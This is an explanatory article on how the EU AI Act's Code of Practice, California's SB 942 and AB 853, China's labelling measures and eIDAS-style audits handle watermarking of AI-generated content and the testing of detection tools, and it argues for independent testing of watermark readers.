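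Under the Code, regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on the number of checks. This could be the Code's most important provision for independence. Google's public site doesn't allow the bulk checks needed to measure its error rates, but Google has signed the Code, so it would need to give researchers another way to run them. However, the Code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attackers, and a company might cite that passage to slow down an unwelcome tester.

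Two further requirements would have helped The Intercept's reporters when Gemini gave contradictory answers about the White House picture. As far as technically feasible, a tool must show whether its result comes from a watermark, a signed record or some other technique. The reporters could then have seen whether the second answer involved SynthID. The tool must also let users download a signed copy of the result that includes the time, the tool's address and a hash of the file, which would stop a company from denying what its tool had reported.

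Someone with a suspicious picture often doesn't know whose tool to try. IPTC points out that fact-checkers have to upload images to each company's system by hand. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way around this:

- **A standard connection**, which lets one piece of software send a query to the right company's reader.
- **A public signpost**, a mark that anyone can read and that identifies the tool to use.
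- **A shared tool**, run by a group of signatories and open to others.

The Code also allows another method that works comparably well. These methods could all save time, but they don't necessarily give an outsider the key. With a signpost, the company still decides whether its watermark is present. A forger might also add a false signpost that sends people to the wrong company's reader, where a clean result wouldn't rule out another company's watermark.

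The tool doesn't have to detect AI-made content that has lost its marks. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the drafters left this optional because they considered such detection too immature to meet the Act's standards.

### Who tests the tool

The final Code requires signatories to test their marks and the tools that read them before launch and regularly afterwards, using "internal benchmarks and industry best practices" until recognised methods emerge. It doesn't require third-party testing. Signatories "may involve independent experts", and the Code defines "may" as optional.

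The company also makes many of the choices that determine how hard the test is, such as which attacks are plausible enough to include. It must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, including content from other sources, but the Code doesn't specify how low the rates must be or require the company to publish the results. An authority can demand the documentation and access to the tools if it gives reasons, so it can repeat the tests, but it doesn't have to.

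This is close to a first-party check, with a regulator able to intervene if needed. Signing the Code of Practice can also reduce outside scrutiny. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and may have to compare their own methods with the Code's, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). This is a sensible reward for signing if the Code is demanding, but for testing, following the Code mostly means that the company has examined itself.

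The same Act requires an outside assessment of some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, but it doesn't require independent tests of watermark readers. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against large AI companies, is responsible for one of these high-risk systems, it must hand the assessment to an approved testing body at the provider's expense. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these rules, which the EU amended in July.

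### Complaints about a tool or a result

The AI Office has sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. That should cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. National authorities supervise most other companies, such as a small firm that builds an image app on someone else's model. Many countries were slow to prepare for this role. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service.

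Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach by a company it supervises. The office can demand information and inspect premises. It also has the powers of EU product regulators, including buying samples under a false identity. Such purchases could help it check whether ordinary customers get the same marks as the company's test accounts. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), if a national authority refers a case, the office must tell it within four months whether it will act.

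These powers are better suited to dealing with a faulty detection tool than with a single wrong result. If a tool wrongly flags a freelance writer's own essay as AI-generated, the writer can complain, but the procedure is for breaches of the Act, and one false alarm doesn't prove a breach when the Code sets no maximum error rate. The Code also gives the writer no right of appeal outside the company. The signed result would at least help the writer show an employer or a court what the tool reported.

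### California adds platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A later law, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, and offer a free tool for finding it. The tool must also accept queries from other software, although providers can set reasonable limits to protect their systems.

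The provider must collect feedback on how well the tool works, but the law doesn't require an audit. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. One continuous violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, a small sum for the largest AI companies. A person whose picture the tool wrongly flags can't sue for those penalties.

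From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance records that follow established standards and show users any information in them about whether the content came from AI or a camera. Platforms must not knowingly remove these records. This goes further than the EU Code, which only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve them. A second company therefore handles the check, unless one company, such as Meta or Google, runs both the platform and the image generator.

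From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must give new devices an option to embed a record of origin in what they record, and turn it on by default, as far as technically feasible. Nobody has to test whether a device signs only pictures that it took, so a camera with the Nikon Z6III's fault could still be sold with its maker's assurance that everything worked.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require more of platforms. AI services must add visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for them. If a platform finds a hidden label, it tells users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares the use of AI, and as suspected AI-generated when it finds only other traces of AI. Platforms therefore provide a check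 that doesn't depend entirely on the AI company. AI companies submit information about their labelling when they register with the authorities, and the internet regulator and other state bodies handle violations. This makes the state the final judge, so someone whose genuine footage embarrasses an official and gets a "suspected" label can expect little help.

### How the EU audits signature companies

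Under eIDAS, companies that certify signatures, seals and time stamps can apply for "qualified" status. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. An accredited auditor must examine the company before it can offer the service, and a national supervisor decides whether to grant the status. The company must then pay for another audit at least every 24 months. The supervisor can order an extra audit at any time, and can withdraw the company's status.

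If someone who has suffered a loss sues a qualified company for failing in its duties, the court presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The AI Act does not give this advantage to a writer whose work is wrongly flagged by a watermark detector.

eIDAS shows that auditors can inspect sensitive keys without publishing them, since these companies depend on secret signing keys. An auditor could examine Anthropic's watermark keys in a similar way. But the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which weakens the auditor's independence. A fault that begins at a random time would also last a year on average before the next two-yearly audit. Such audits might reveal careless security, but they would be a poor way to catch a break-in like DigiNotar's, which became public within weeks.

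### Whether independent tests would come too soon

Regulators and companies have a reasonable case for moving slowly. Accredited auditors check signature companies against standards that European bodies began developing more than a decade before eIDAS took effect. Watermarks have no comparable standard, and the Code's drafters found established standards only for signed records. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission hasn't identified any single technique that meets the Act's requirements.

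A premature standard could also favour the wrong methods. If its test covered only cropping and compression, companies would design watermarks to survive those, and a new technique that resisted AI editing but survived cropping slightly less well might fail. Microsoft's researchers want lawmakers to raise their expectations gradually as the technology improves. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, they warn that some legal requirements are technically impossible to meet. California, for example, requires hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but skilled attackers can remove today's watermarks. Microsoft would benefit from lighter rules, but independent tests of SynthID-Text and other watermarks support its technical point.

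Critics such as Nemecek and colleagues reply that the provider now calibrates its own reader, decides who can use it and rules on disputes. They also criticise the Code for lacking a shared way to query readers, but they overlook its February 2027 deadline. Their central complaint about testing is correct, because a regulator that sees only a company's own results can punish it more easily for missing paperwork than for a bad reader.

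The chance of getting caught affects whether a fine works. Suppose that repairing a faulty reader would cost €500,000 and that leaving it alone risks a €15 million fine:

| Chance that the authority discovers the fault | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €150,000 | Leave the fault |
| 5% | €750,000 | Repair it |
| 20% | €3 million | Repair it |

This leaves out damage to the company's reputation, and a very large company would face a much higher maximum fine. But it shows why outside testing matters even if penalties are severe. Critics who call a self-tested duty unenforceable slightly overstate the problem, because researchers with unlimited access could make discovery more likely for image and audio readers. They couldn't do the same for secret keys, which only an inspector can examine.

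The industry's argument is also stronger against a fixed pass mark than against an independent tester. An outside laboratory could repeat a company's own tests on files the company had never seen, then publish the error rates without declaring a pass or fail. That wouldn't favour any particular watermark. Cost is a fairer objection, since about half of the July signatories were small or recent companies. But many of them use another company's model or marking tool, and the Code lets them rely on that supplier's tests. Regulators could therefore start with the few suppliers whose tools many others use.

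The Commission could eventually impose such a rule, because the amended Article 50(7) lets it set common rules for marking and detection if it finds the Code inadequate. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. To impose the rule, the Commission would have to reverse its finding on a code whose drafting it organised. It has promised to monitor results, and the best reason to reconsider would be error rates published by outside researchers.

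### Enforcement so far

Neither the EU nor California appears to have announced a fine under these marking rules by early December 2026. That is little evidence of whether companies comply, because California's duties were four months old and the EU's had applied to older systems for only a few days. The Faegre Drinker (2026) summary describes the Commission's guidelines as the main reference for national authorities assessing compliance. The Commission approved the text in July, but the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).
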